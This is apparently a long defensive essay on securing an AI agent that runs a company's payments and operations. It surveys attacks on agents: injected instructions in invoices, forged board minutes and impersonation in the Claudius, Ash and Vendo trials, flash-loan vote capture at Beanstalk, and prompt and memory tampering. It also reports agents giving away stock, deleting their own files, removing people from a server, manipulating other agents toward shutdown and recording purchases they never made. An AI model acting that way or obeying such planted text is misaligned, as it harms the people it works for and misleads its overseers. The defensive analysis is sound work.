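A filter is a separate program, often a small language model, that scores incoming text and holds back anything that resembles an attack. It is the easiest defence to add because it requires no change to the main model. In the carton case, it would scan the false invoice before the AI executive read it.

Filters also raise false alarms. Suppose one outside message in 1,000 is an attack, and a filter catches 90% of attacks but also flags 2% of honest messages. It will flag about 20 honest messages for each attack it catches. Unless someone checks every flagged message, some suppliers and customers will get no reply. But people tend to check less carefully after finding nothing wrong 20 times in a row.

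Nasr and colleagues got over 90% of their attacks past three of the four filters they tested, and 71% past the fourth. Combining several filters did not solve the problem. Many of the successful attacks looked like routine office procedure, so a filter strict enough to stop them would also have blocked a lot of legitimate mail.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested this weakness with 4,200 pairs of business emails. The two emails in each pair differed in a single clause, and in one email that clause claimed that someone had already authorised the assistant to act. Two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard filter scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the emails apart, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

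Meta had trained these filters to spot crude commands, so the test went beyond what they were designed to do. A careful human who saw only the email would also struggle, since a true claim of approval and a false one can be worded identically. But a thief can choose to send the kind of email the filters weren't trained to spot. A filter is still worth having to catch the many crude attempts, but its score should not be the reason for giving the AI executive a higher payment limit.

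### Teaching the model to resist

The easiest way to make the model itself more resistant is to add a warning to its instructions. One version marks which text is trusted, and another repeats the board's task after the outside text to keep it prominent. With these defenses, as few as 1% of a standard set of attacks succeeded. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to these defenses, more than 95% succeeded against both.

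Developers can also train the model to resist injected instructions by showing it many examples and adjusting it to prefer answers that ignore them. This adds no extra step when the model is in use, and most companies get whatever resistance their supplier has trained in. The results vary widely. In a standard test, only 2% of attacks reportedly succeeded against Meta SecAlign, a version of the Llama model with this training, but 96% of adapted attacks did.

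The same training can damage judgement. In the paired emails, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested the original Llama and SecAlign on tasks that did not allow them to send anything. When the email claimed authority, Llama sent a message anyway 54.0% of the time and SecAlign 88.2%. SecAlign did so nearly as often when the email made no such claim, so false authority was not the main cause. SecAlign seems to have learned to ignore a certain style of attack without learning when it had permission to act.

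SecAlign also gave fewer warnings. The researchers asked both models to summarise emails and flag anything suspicious, and tested them with 4,300 injections written by people. Neither model obeyed any of them, but Llama flagged 89.8% and SecAlign only 54.6%. If an AI executive ignores an attack without reporting it, the company avoids a loss that day, but the directors don't learn that someone is trying to attack it.

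SecAlign is one model, and its problems may not carry over to others. Anthropic's figures show a large improvement, though the tests may have differed in difficulty. In Gray Swan's testing, 4.7% of single attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded. Less than a year later, the success rate against Opus 5 was 2.0%, even with 15 attempts. Schneier on Security argues that prevention remains impossible in general but that blocking in specific cases is getting much better. Training makes successful attacks rarer and harder, but it doesn't limit the damage when one succeeds.

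Clear instructions can help prevent a related mistake, in which an agent treats permission for one request as permission for another. In a test with no attacker, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave agents email threads in which a colleague asked for a permitted internal task and an unapproved message to an outsider. GPT-5.2 sent the message in 65% of 100 scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user's instructions included a rule that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. So the example company's board should write down what the AI executive may not do as well as what it may, which takes little effort.

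### Keeping outside text from choosing actions

A stricter approach is to assume that outside text will sometimes fool the model and to design the software so that this does less harm. The best-known design is CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026) builds on CaMeL and describes how it works.

CaMeL uses two language models. The planning model receives only the trusted request and writes a short program that lists the steps to take. The reading model extracts the values the program needs, such as an amount or a date, from outside text. It cannot call tools or send instructions to the planning model. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs the program and makes the tool calls.

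In the carton case, the board's order might produce a program with four steps: get the amount and order number from the invoice, look up the purchase order, look up the supplier's account on file, and pay if the amounts match. The thief's passage reaches the reading model and may well fool it. But the program has no step that edits supplier records, and the reading model can't add one.

An attacker could still try to corrupt a value that the program uses. Suppose the planning model wrote a program that takes the account number from the invoice. CaMeL labels every value with where it came from and who may see it, and the interpreter checks these labels against a fixed policy before each tool call. If the example company's policy prohibited payments to account numbers labelled as coming from email, the interpreter would block the payment.

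*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares CaMeL with sandboxing, which confines a program to certain permitted functions. If the sandbox allows email, an injected instruction can still send secrets out in a believable message. CaMeL can block that message because it tracks where the contents came from. It also doesn't require retraining the model or access to its internals, which suits a company that rents its model.

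The design is less flexible because the planning model must decide on the steps before the message is read. Someone also has to write the policies and keep them current, and a company of 40 people may have nobody who can do this. *Operationalizing CaMeL* also points out that the programs use a restricted form of Python, and Python's flexibility makes it hard to prove in advance where information can flow.

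CaMeL also doesn't catch false information. If a dishonest supplier adds 4% to a bill and the purchase order is loose enough to allow it, every step runs correctly and the company overpays. An attacker can also trick the reading model into reporting the wrong date or amount, and CaMeL can't enforce a policy that someone forgot to write.

In October 2025 Meta published a simpler design rule, the Agents Rule of Two. It says that an agent should have at most two of these three properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, a person or another reliable check must approve what the agent does.

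A director can apply this rule without knowing how to program. The example company's AI executive breaks it by having all three properties: it reads strangers' invoices, holds the bank credential and makes payments. The company could split it into an agent that reads the mail but can't pay and another that pays without seeing the mail. But if the first agent writes a free-text summary for the second, the summary can carry the thief's instructions. Limiting the handover to an order number, an amount and a date removes most of that risk.

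The rule can also allow harmful combinations. An agent that reads competitors' websites and sets prices, but has no access to private data, passes because it has only two of the properties, unless the company counts its price list as a sensitive system. A rival could still feed the agent false prices.

### Whether an executive can work this way

Much of an executive's job is acting on outside information. A supplier goes bankrupt, a customer offers a large order on unusual terms, or a carrier changes its rates, and the right response depends on a message nobody planned for. An AI executive designed so that such messages never affect its choice of action could only do routine work, such as processing payments.

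Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no fixed policy solves this problem. Suppose someone emails the agent to request a travel refund and claims that the head of department has approved it. The agent sees the same words whether the claim is true or forged. If it pays with probability *q*, it pays a forger with probability *q* and refuses an honest employee with probability 1 − *q*. These two error rates add up to 1, so reducing one increases the other. A system that ignores all claims in outside text has *q* = 0 and will refuse every genuine approval that arrives this way.

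The argument holds only if the agent cannot check the claim. If it can look up the approval in a register that outsiders can't edit, real and forged approvals no longer look the same to it, and both error rates can fall. The researchers acknowledge that their proof does not show how often an agent will face claims it cannot check. That depends on the company and how much it spends on checking.

The example company can check a great deal of what is done with its most dangerous powers, such as making payments. Suppose it receives 30 invoices a day, and 27 match a purchase order and an account already on file. A strict design can pay those 27 without human involvement. An employee spends ten minutes checking each of the other three. If a supplier has changed banks, the employee phones it on a number the company already had. This is an out-of-band check, which means confirming a request through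 a channel the requester did not supply. These checks take half an hour a day and would have stopped the carton fraud.

Customer complaints are harder to handle because the message has to influence the outcome. The company can let the reading model choose from a short list of actions, such as replacing the goods, refunding up to $30 or passing the case to a person. A customer who tricks the model then gets, at most, the most generous option on the list. However, an unusual complaint that deserves some other response must wait for an employee.

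Contracts are the documents least suited to having a reading model extract fixed fields. The model can extract the price, length and notice period, but the danger may lie in a clause that fits none of those fields. Any system that weighs the full text and can also sign is vulnerable to whatever the other side has written. The workable compromise is to let the AI executive read freely, negotiate and draft, but without the ability to sign.

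Under these arrangements the AI executive would keep control of routine payments and act within limits almost everywhere else. If a board wants it to handle unforeseen messages and also to pay, sign and edit records without approval, the board must rely on the model's ability to resist hidden instructions, which attackers who adapt their methods have repeatedly overcome. Strict designs also depend on the trusted request being genuine, because CaMeL's planning model would write a program from forged board papers just as it would from real ones.

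## Checking who may give it orders and resisting persuasion

If an AI executive will take orders from an attacker openly, he doesn't need to hide them in an invoice. He can impersonate a principal, as the fraudsters who robbed Arup did by imitating its finance chief. He can write under his own name but forge a principal's decision, for example by attaching minutes of a board meeting that never happened. Or he can argue, plead and complain until the system complies, without lying about who he is or what the board has decided.

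A defence against one of these attacks may do nothing against another. A login stops a stranger who claims to be a director, but not an employee who logs in as himself and attaches forged minutes. If the directors sign their resolutions in a way that software can check, it can detect the forgery too. Neither measure helps against a customer who spends two hours arguing for a free replacement.

Much of the evidence comes from trials in which office workers tried to trick an AI shopkeeper. The sums were small, but the agents traded real goods and the workers were inventive.

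### The Wall Street Journal trial

In mid-November 2025, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs, a startup that builds AI-run businesses, put a vending machine in the newsroom of The Wall Street Journal. An AI agent called Claudius, instructed to make a profit, ordered the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. The machine was a cabinet and a fridge with no sensors or locks, so Claudius relied on a journalist to record what was inside.

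The first version ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and followed its rules while only a handful of people could write to it. Then the newspaper opened the chat to nearly 70 journalists. Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, tried to convince Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962 in the basement of Moscow State University. After hours and more than 140 messages between them, Claudius played along and declared a free-for-all that was meant to last a day.

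Rob Barry, the director of data journalism, instead invented a company policy on disclosing people's identities in the chat. He told Claudius that it was violating the policy and had to stop charging for goods. Claudius cut every price to zero. Around the same time, it approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them all away. By then it had lost more than $1,000. AI Incident Database's *Report 6754* (2025) preserves the article's original headline, which gives the loss as hundreds of dollars. The newsroom returned the PlayStation, which may account for the difference.

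After a week Anthropic brought in a second version that ran on a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to supervise Claudius. For a while the two agents refused price cuts and special requests. Long then returned with a PDF that described the business as a Delaware public-benefit corporation whose mission included fun for the newspaper's employees. She also supplied minutes of a board meeting that listed people from the chat as directors. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Seymour's power to approve decisions and halted all for-profit sales. Claudius told Seymour, who accepted the decision after the two discussed it, and everything was free again.

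Neither Long nor Barry pretended to be anyone else. Long first succeeded through persuasion alone, but Barry's attack and Long's second one relied on decisions that nobody with authority had made. Seymour, the second agent, added little protection against the minutes because it heard of them from Claudius, and neither agent seems to have had a list of the real directors to check them against.

Anthropic and Andon Labs suspected that the original instructions got lost among weeks of conversation as the context window filled up. Anthropic's own account of the wider experiment, *Project Vend* (2025), also blames the models' training to be helpful, which led them to do business like a friend who wants to be nice. Neither explanation has had a controlled test.

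The trial probably makes AI agents look easier to fool than a commercial product would be. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, said the model had fewer guardrails than Anthropic's public models. Anthropic also added no new defences against jailbreaks, which are messages designed to make a model break its rules. But the journalists were competing only for snacks, and a fraud gang trying to steal $2 million would have more reason to persist than Long did.

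### The false election in Anthropic's office

Anthropic's own staff had already led Claudius to declare one of them chief executive. During a vote on a name for the new chief executive agent, an employee called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague then claimed, without evidence, that an entire part of the organisation had voted for that name, and Claudius accepted the claim. When the colleague proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that Mihir himself had been elected the actual chief executive of the business. The people overseeing the project had to return the post to Seymour.

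The colleague had forged a vote count but had not asked for Mihir to run the company. Claudius seems to have confused naming an agent with appointing a person. An election needs a list of voters, a count that someone can repeat and a fixed statement of what the vote decides. Claudius appears to have taken one man's word for the count. Anthropic could undo the result because its staff controlled the system from outside the chat.

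An agent that ignored every unproven claim from a colleague would miss some true warnings. An engineer at Anthropic proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures, and Seymour cancelled the plan. The law is real, but so far as the published accounts show, Seymour had no better evidence for it than Claudius had for Barry's invented policy. An agent can look up a statute, and a company can make its own rules just as easy to check by keeping them in one place that the agent can read and ordinary staff cannot edit.

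### Twenty researchers and six agents

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026) describes a test of six agents that had far more freedom than a shopkeeper. Each had memory files, access to email and the chat service Discord, and its own virtual computer on which it could run commands. Four ran on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent's principal was its human owner. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail.

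The team found at least ten significant security breaches. It was looking for single counterexamples, so the study can show that an attack is possible but not how often it would work. The agents could also rewrite their own instructions and had no restrictions on their tools, a looser setup than a careful company would allow.

In one case a researcher changed his Discord display name to "Chris", the name of the owner of an agent called Ash. Ash had already marked him as suspicious in that channel and refused him, because a Discord account's ID stays the same when its display name changes. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash had no record there of the earlier conversation and accepted him as Chris. The researcher got Ash to delete the files that held its memory, tool settings and role description, and then to give him administrative access, which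 left him in full control of the agent.

Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's fixed ID into the agent's instructions, so the comparison doesn't depend on the history of one channel. They caution that this solves the problem only on Discord. A company whose AI executive also takes email and phone calls needs proof of identity that works on all of them.

Another researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server. Ash stored only a link to the document in its memory, and the link led to a web page that the researcher could still edit after Ash had agreed to the text. He later added holidays on which agents should behave in particular ways. On one of these, "Agents' Security Test Day", Ash tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down. When he added a list of banned members and asked Ash to enforce it, Ash removed people from the server, including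 members of the research team. Ash also sent the link to another agent without being asked.

Pressure also worked without a false identity. Ash had published a post naming six researchers without their consent, and one of them, Alex, complained. He rejected every remedy as too small. Ash offered to remove his name, then deleted all the researchers' names from its memory files, and finally agreed to leave the server and stopped answering other people. It refused only to erase its memory file entirely. This ended when the owner told Ash that the server was Ash's own and that it should kick out anyone who wanted it gone. An identity check would have found nothing wrong, because Alex was who he said he was and his grievance was genuine. But he had no authority to remove Ash from the server, and his complaint should have gone to the owner.

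Two agents, Doug and Mira, passed an impersonation test for a poor reason. A researcher emailed them posing as their owner, Andy, and claimed that an impostor had taken over Andy's Discord account. Neither agent believed the email. To make sure, they asked the Discord account whether it was really Andy, and it said it was. An impostor would have given the same answer. The agents also rejected every other form of proof the researcher offered. Doug replied that accepting them meant "letting you define what counts as proof". That principle is sound, but a real owner who had lost his accounts would have had no way to prove his identity to them.

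The display-name case shows a drawback of the usual advice to restart long conversations. Restarting more often could help if Claudius gave in partly because its context window was full, but Ash failed because it had started a new conversation and lost its suspicion of the man it was talking to. A company can restart conversations without losing such warnings by storing them outside the model. The harness can attach a note to the sender's fixed account ID and add it to the model's input whenever that account writes, even in a new conversation.

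### The Fortune trial

Agents had some success resisting persuasion by June 2026. Ahead of a conference that month, Andon Labs gave about 25 Fortune editors and reporters access to Vendo, an agent whose job was to buy supplies for attendees. Vendo refused their requests for edible insects, firearms and marijuana. One editor then used Claude to forge a letter on hotel letterhead that named senior Fortune staff and instructed Vendo to treat the request as officially approved. Vendo rejected that too, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*.

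Vendo may have refused because of the goods requested and paid little attention to the letter. Lukas Petersson, Andon Labs' co-founder, reacted with relief that illegal goods were not so easy to get from an AI, which suggests that the letter supported a request of that sort. Long's minutes supported a request for free snacks, so the different outcomes do not show that agents have learned to spot forgeries. A forged letter supporting an ordinary request, such as delivery to a different hotel, would have been a better test of whether the agent checks authority.

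Even a clean refusal would be weak evidence on its own, because an agent that accepted half of all forged letters would still refuse a single letter half the time. To be 95% confident that it accepts fewer than 1%, a tester would need 299 refusals in a row, assuming the letters are independent and resemble what real attackers would send. Early failed attacks can be misleading. In the study by Shapira and colleagues, several researchers tried and failed to impersonate an owner before one of them found the trick with the private channel.

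A test should also include genuine orders, because an agent that refused everybody would pass any test that used only forged orders but be impossible to manage. One Fortune employee asked Vendo to shut itself down and hand control back to a human, and it refused. Whether that refusal was correct or alarming depends on whether the employee had authority over Vendo.

With dozens of requests arriving at once, Vendo lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it had not made. It then rushed to order everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived barely in time. These false records also make verification harder, because an employee who wants to confirm an order may consult the agent's own notes.

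### Manipulation between trading agents

An AI executive will increasingly negotiate with other companies' software. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft-led project, simulated a market in which customers' AI agents searched for restaurants or building contractors, questioned the businesses' agents and paid for an order. All the customers and businesses were invented, and the team ran each experiment five times.

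Some businesses put false claims in their descriptions. They invented certificates, prizes and thousands of happy customers, or warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others used prompt injection, either a plain command to choose them or a fake emergency notice that their competitors were under investigation.

The results depended heavily on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any of the tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly held firm, though the emergency notice had some effect on Gemini. The injected commands often made GPT-4o and two smaller open models send all payments to the dishonest business. The two smaller models also paid more to businesses with invented awards and reviews. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is out of date, but a company that runs a small model for routine purchases to save money could still face the same problem.

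The agents also favored early offers. When offers arrived one after another, every model chose the first 60% to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times. In some conditions Sonnet 4.5, the model that best resisted the false claims, took the first offer every time. A carton supplier who replied to the example company within a second could therefore overcharge it without lying.

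The harness can largely remove the advantage of speed by holding all offers until a deadline and then showing them to the model together. The study did not test this, but it has a fair chance of working because the better models showed little preference for any position in a list of businesses from search results.

### A procedure for verified orders

Claudius, Seymour and Ash all had to judge from a conversation whether someone had authority over them. A company can take that judgement away from the model by listing in advance who may give which orders and having the harness check each order against the list.

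Suppose the example company has five directors. Its register of principals might look like this:

| Who gives the order | What they may order | What the harness requires |
|---|---|---|
| Any three directors together | New goals, higher limits, changes to this register | Three digital signatures, then a two-day wait |
| Any one director | A pause, or a lower limit | One digital signature; it takes effect at once |
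| The finance manager | Corrections to supplier records | A login with a physical security key, and a phone call to the supplier |
| Warehouse staff | Stock worth up to $500 | A company login |
| Customers, suppliers, anyone else | Nothing, though they may ask and inform | Nothing |

The register should identify people by fixed account IDs and keys, since anyone can copy a display name. The AI executive needs to read the register but must not be able to edit it. An administrator who could add names without anyone else's approval could make himself a director, so changing the register should require the same three signatures as raising a payment limit.

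A digital signature is a number that software computes from a document and a secret key. Each director keeps a secret key, ideally on a small device that never reveals it, and the harness holds a matching public key that can check signatures but not create them. If anyone changes even one character of the document after the director signs it, the check fails. A picture of a handwritten signature doesn't offer this protection, because a thief can paste it under any text.

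A signed resolution should state exactly which setting changes, the new value, a serial number and an expiry date. Without the last two, a thief could take a genuine resolution from last December that raised the payment limit for the Christmas season and send it again in June. The harness rejects any resolution with a used serial number or a past expiry date.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which over 60 organisations including Mastercard and PayPal helped to develop, similarly uses signed "Mandates" to handle payments that agents start. Bansal and colleagues mention it among several new standards for how agents communicate. Such a mandate could carry a customer's authority to another company's system, but the example company would still have to decide who may sign on its behalf.

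The harness, not the model, should check signatures and change settings. A model might accept a document's claim that somebody has already verified it, but ordinary software that computes the signature ignores that claim. If the check succeeds, the harness makes the change and then notifies the model.

All of this rests on the rule that no document proves its own authority, which a director can remember without knowing cryptography. Whoever writes a document can include letterhead, a list of directors and a record of a unanimous vote. Long's minutes, for example, named the people whose authority they relied on. The rule also applies to links and to messages between agents. The harness should store the approved text rather than a link to it, because someone may later change the text at that address. Claudius's message to Seymour about the board's decision had no more authority than the PDF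 it came from.

Some orders need an out-of-band check, which means confirming them through a channel the requester did not supply. If an email asks the finance manager to change a supplier's bank account, she phones the number in the company's own records, not the one in the email. The channel must also be independent of whatever may have failed, and Doug and Mira got this wrong. The register should say in advance what happens when a director loses his phone and his email account together. Two other directors could meet him in person and sign a replacement key, so that a genuine owner could regain access, which those agents refused to allow.

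Persuasion is harder to deal with because it often concerns decisions that the AI executive is allowed to make. The register helps when someone argues for something outside his role. A customer can argue for 140 messages that the shop should be free, but he has no authority to change prices. If he wants a refund within the AI's discretion, however, he may well persuade it to pay the maximum. The company can cap the refund and have the harness pass the case to an employee after, say, ten messages, which removes the incentive to keep arguing. Some honest customers with complicated problems will then have to wait for a person.

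### When the vote itself is valid

Everything so far assumes that a genuine decision by the principals is safe to follow. The theft from Beanstalk, a cryptocurrency project, challenges that assumption because the attacker won a real vote. *Clever Cryptocurrency Theft* (Schneier, 2022) explains that people had votes in proportion to how much of the currency they owned. Software counted the votes and carried out the result. Beanstalk was a DAO, like the one in which the robot Mika had a role, and no human officer reviewed the result before the money moved.

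On 16 April 2022 the attacker filed a proposal with Beanstalk that appeared to donate funds to Ukraine. *The Vulnerable Nature of Decentralized Governance in DeFi* (2023) describes how he used a technical feature of the blockchain to hide the proposal's real effect. Beanstalk's rules allowed an emergency vote to take effect once a proposal was 24 hours old, so he waited a day.

He then took out a flash loan, a loan without collateral that the borrower receives and repays within a single blockchain transaction. CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* describes the steps. He borrowed about $1 billion in various currencies, converted it into tokens that carried votes and deposited them with Beanstalk. This gave his proposal over 78% of the vote, more than the two-thirds it needed. He immediately triggered the emergency procedure, took the project's assets and repaid the loan, all in the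 same transaction. The attack cost Beanstalk about $182 million and left him with about $76 million, according to *SoK*, a survey of attacks on DAOs by Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2024).

Before carrying out the proposal, the software checked that voting had begun, that 24 hours had passed, that the proposal had enough votes, and that it had not expired or already been carried out. All of these conditions held. An out-of-band call to the majority owner would also have confirmed the order, because the attacker was the majority owner at that moment.

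The 24-hour wait failed because it came before the vote. During the wait, the other owners saw an odd proposal with little support, and when the support arrived they had no time to react. A wait after the proposal had won would have given them a chance to stop it. Requiring people to hold their tokens for some time before voting would have made the loan useless, since the attacker had to repay it within the same transaction. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) identifies the missing holding period as the weakness and proposes giving more weight to tokens held for longer.

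Beanstalk had paid for a security audit. Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack* reports that the auditor, Omniscia, said the attacked code differed from the code it had examined, and that the developers disputed this. Either way, an approval covers only the version the reviewer saw. Directors who sign a resolution should likewise see the exact change the harness will make, because a description may mislead them, as the donation to Ukraine did in Beanstalk's case. After the theft, the project could do little but ask for the money back. Morris (2022), in *Hackers stole $182 million in crypto*, reports that it offered the attacker a $1.8 million bounty for returning 90% of the money.

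A patient attacker can satisfy a holding period by buying votes instead of borrowing them. In November 2023 someone spent ten hours buying tokens in Indexed Finance, a largely abandoned DAO, and proposed to give himself control of its funds. A founder called on the other owners to vote, and they narrowly defeated the proposal. Six days later another attacker tried with more tokens, and there were too few votes to stop him. The defenders had an earlier proposal pending that would have locked everyone out of the funds permanently, and the attacker settled for about $10,000. The waiting period helped because people were watching and had a way to respond.

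Feichtinger and colleagues note that researchers have also documented vote buying among shareholders of traditional companies. At the example company, an investor who gained a majority of the shares could replace three directors on Monday, and by that evening the new ones could sign a valid order to raise the payment limit to $2 million. The register could slow this down by not counting a new director's key towards higher limits for 30 days. The harness could alert all five directors, and any who have just left, as soon as someone files a resolution. The board could also set a payment ceiling at the bank that no order to the AI executive can lift.

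These delays apply only to orders that give the AI executive more power. A single director can pause the AI immediately, so a legitimate board does not have to wait two days to stop a loss. A spiteful director could misuse this to halt the company's payments, but late payments are much easier to fix than the loss of all the company's cash.

The same delays help if a thief steals three directors' keys. A signature shows only that someone used the key, so the harness could not distinguish the thief's resolution from a real one. The directors would have two days to notice an order they never signed, as long as the alert reaches them through an account the thief does not control.

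## Securing its accounts, memory, model and robot body

An attacker who can edit the harness can remove its check on the directors' signatures, without having to fool the model or the directors. An attacker can also copy the bank credential, rewrite the board's standing instructions or add a false note to memory without tricking anyone. Many of these attacks are ordinary computer break-ins, and ordinary security measures work against them. But the damage can be unusually broad, because one altered sentence in the instructions or memory can affect every decision the AI executive makes afterwards.

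### Stolen credentials

Only the harness enforces the example company's $50,000 ceiling and hourly limit on payments, so a thief with a copy of the bank credential can contact the bank from his own computer and send all $2 million in a single payment. The company should ask its bank to enforce the same limits and to accept the credential only from the company's network address.

Credentials often leak through carelessness. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes a healthcare technology company that ran nine AI agents. One agent's startup file contained 12 keys in plain text, including one for the company's code and another for the cloud service that supplied the agent's model. Any program on a second agent's machine could read the file that held all of that agent's credentials. The security firm SRLabs found an AI agent whose server revealed the administrator's username and password without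 a login. The password was also common enough for an attacker to guess.

Maiti's remedy is a credential proxy, a small separate program that holds the keys. The agent sends each request to the proxy, which adds the key and forwards the request. Because the agent never has the key, an attacker can't trick it into revealing one. The proxy can also limit the number of requests and refuse unapproved destinations, while a separate network rule blocks and logs any other connection the agent attempts.

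An attacker who controls the agent can still make payments through the proxy, but can't steal the key and use it later. Maiti helped to secure the system he reports on. His 90 days of results show that the company found and removed exposed keys, which is weaker evidence of security than surviving a determined attack would be.

The clearest sign of a stolen bank credential is a payment in the bank's records that does not appear in the harness's log. Software can compare the two every few minutes. If credentials expire after an hour, old copies become useless, but a thief with a fresh copy needs only a minute to use it. The company also needs a list of its credentials and who can cancel each one, because the order in which it cancels them matters during an attack.

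### The Jack & Jill test

An attacker can log in without stealing a credential if the login system will issue him one. The security startup CodeWall has built an AI agent that looks for ways to break into computer systems. In March 2026 the company published accounts of two of the agent's tests. CodeWall's *AI vs AI* covers Jack & Jill, a London recruitment startup where an AI agent called Jack talks to job seekers and another, Jill, works for employers.

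CodeWall's agent combined four flaws. A tool for reading job advertisements also fetched the platform's internal documents and login settings. The settings showed that a test mode was still on, which let anyone log in with a fixed code and an email address they did not own. The software then assigned each user to the company whose domain appeared in their address. Finally, it granted administrator rights without checking that the user had used the employers' login.

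CodeWall tried this on its own company's account. It could read colleagues' details and a signed contract, edit job posts and use the company's AI assistant. CodeWall says the same steps would have worked against any customer, including Anthropic and Stripe, which is plausible given the flaws, but it did not demonstrate this. Its claim that the agent needed less than an hour is also hard to assess, because its timeline starts on 28 February and lists the takeover as confirmed on 5 March.

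The Decoder's *Codewall's AI agent hacked an AI recruiter* notes that all the details come from CodeWall and that nobody had published an independent check. In Sowash's *Hacking Jack & Jill*, a podcast interview, CodeWall's founder Paul Price said that he had not arranged the test beforehand and that it was partly marketing. By his account, Jack & Jill's founder replied within the hour, and the team soon fixed the flaws and accepted a draft of the article as factual.

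CodeWall's agent also spent 28 rounds trying to talk Jack into revealing confidential information, at one point claiming to be Donald Trump and the company's new owner. Jack addressed the agent as "Mr. President" but refused. Testing only Jack's language model would have missed the more dangerous problem, which was that the login software around it gave a stranger administrator rights.

The example company should turn off test logins before its AI executive starts work, and it should check a user's permissions at every request. It should also alert the directors whenever a new administrator account appears, because an account that nobody remembers creating is a strong sign of a break-in.

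### Whether an attacker could rewrite Lilli's instructions

CodeWall also tested Lilli, an AI assistant that more than 40,000 McKinsey employees use for research and client work. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* says its agent gained full read and write access to Lilli's database within two hours. According to The Stack, the test cost $20 in AI usage.

The agent found 22 places where Lilli accepted requests from other programs without a login. One was open to SQL injection, in which a database runs part of an attacker's input as a command. Lilli's developers had kept the values in a request separate from database commands, but not the field names. CodeWall says the flaw exposed 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts.

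McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirms a vulnerability and says the company fixed it within hours. McKinsey and an outside forensics firm found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data. The Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws* quotes a person close to McKinsey as saying the files themselves were stored separately and "never at risk". By that account, CodeWall reached only a list of file names. The newspaper also reports that Price was CodeWall's only employee.

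In *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026), the security analyst Edward Kiledjian considers the flaw credible but CodeWall's claims overstated. He says CodeWall blurs the difference between data it could have reached, data it opened and data it took. He also doubts the two-hour figure and questions whether McKinsey's policy for outside security researchers covered this test. His objections are fair, especially since CodeWall published no technical proof and sells this kind of testing. However, Price told The Stack that McKinsey's staff read and amended CodeWall's article before publication. If that is true, CodeWall is unlikely to have made the story up.

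CodeWall says that Lilli's system prompts, its standing instructions, were in the same database and that an attacker could have rewritten them with a single command. It does not claim to have done so. McKinsey did not mention the instructions in its statement. The vulnerable part of Lilli saved users' searches, so an attacker's input went into a command that wrote to the database. That command could have changed the instructions only if the account running it had permission to do so, and CodeWall published no evidence about the account's permissions.

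Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* presents "95 writable system prompts" as fact. CodeWall's own article mentions 95 configurations among what its agent found, but does not document a successful change to any of them. An attacker could probably have rewritten Lilli's instructions, but nobody has shown this publicly.

Changing an AI executive's instructions usually does more harm than stealing its data, because an attacker who changes the instructions controls what the system does until the company notices. Someone who copies the customer list can misuse only the information on it. Stolen data might still be the worst outcome for a consultancy that holds its clients' merger plans.

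Defences against prompt injection would not help much either. Filters scan only outside text, and a model trained to favour its standing instructions over an email would follow the attacker's version of those instructions. A McKinsey consultant might question a strange answer from Lilli, but the example company's AI executive makes payments without anyone reading its reasons.

### Protecting the standing instructions

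Suppose an attacker adds one sentence to the example company's instructions, saying that invoices under $4,000 no longer need a purchase order. He then sends three false invoices a week for $3,900 each. The AI executive correctly follows its instructions and pays them, so the company loses about $608,000 in a year.

Bastion's *McKinsey's AI Platform Got Hacked*, a security vendor's guide, recommends storing the instructions outside the application's database, keeping every past version and sending an alert after any change. Only a few administrators should be able to edit them, not the account that runs the application. CodeWall warned that a changed prompt leaves no trace in the logs, but Kiledjian points out that this depends on what the company records, so the example company can log every change.

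Bastion also recommends checking the instructions' hash, a short code that software computes from a text and that changes if the text does. The harness can compute the hash each time it loads the instructions and compare it with the approved one. But an attacker who can edit both the instructions and the approved hash will pass this check. Digital signatures are safer, because the attacker would need the directors' secret keys to sign a new version. If the check fails, the harness should suspend payments and alert the directors.

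The AI executive must not be able to edit its own instructions. In OpenClaw, the software behind the agents in Maiti's study, an agent can change every file that contains its instructions. An attacker who fools such an agent once can therefore get it to write his order into its permanent instructions.

### Tampering with memory

Memory is harder to protect because the AI executive has to write to it every day, and the directors can't sign every note. An attacker with access to the memory files can add notes without messaging the executive. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) found that instructions planted in memory and instruction files succeeded where attacks from outside failed.

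Cisco analyzed a version of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, that loaded the first 200 lines of its memory files into the system prompt. The model treated those lines as the user's own words. An attacker could alter the files through a software package that ran hidden commands during installation, without having to trick the agent with a message.

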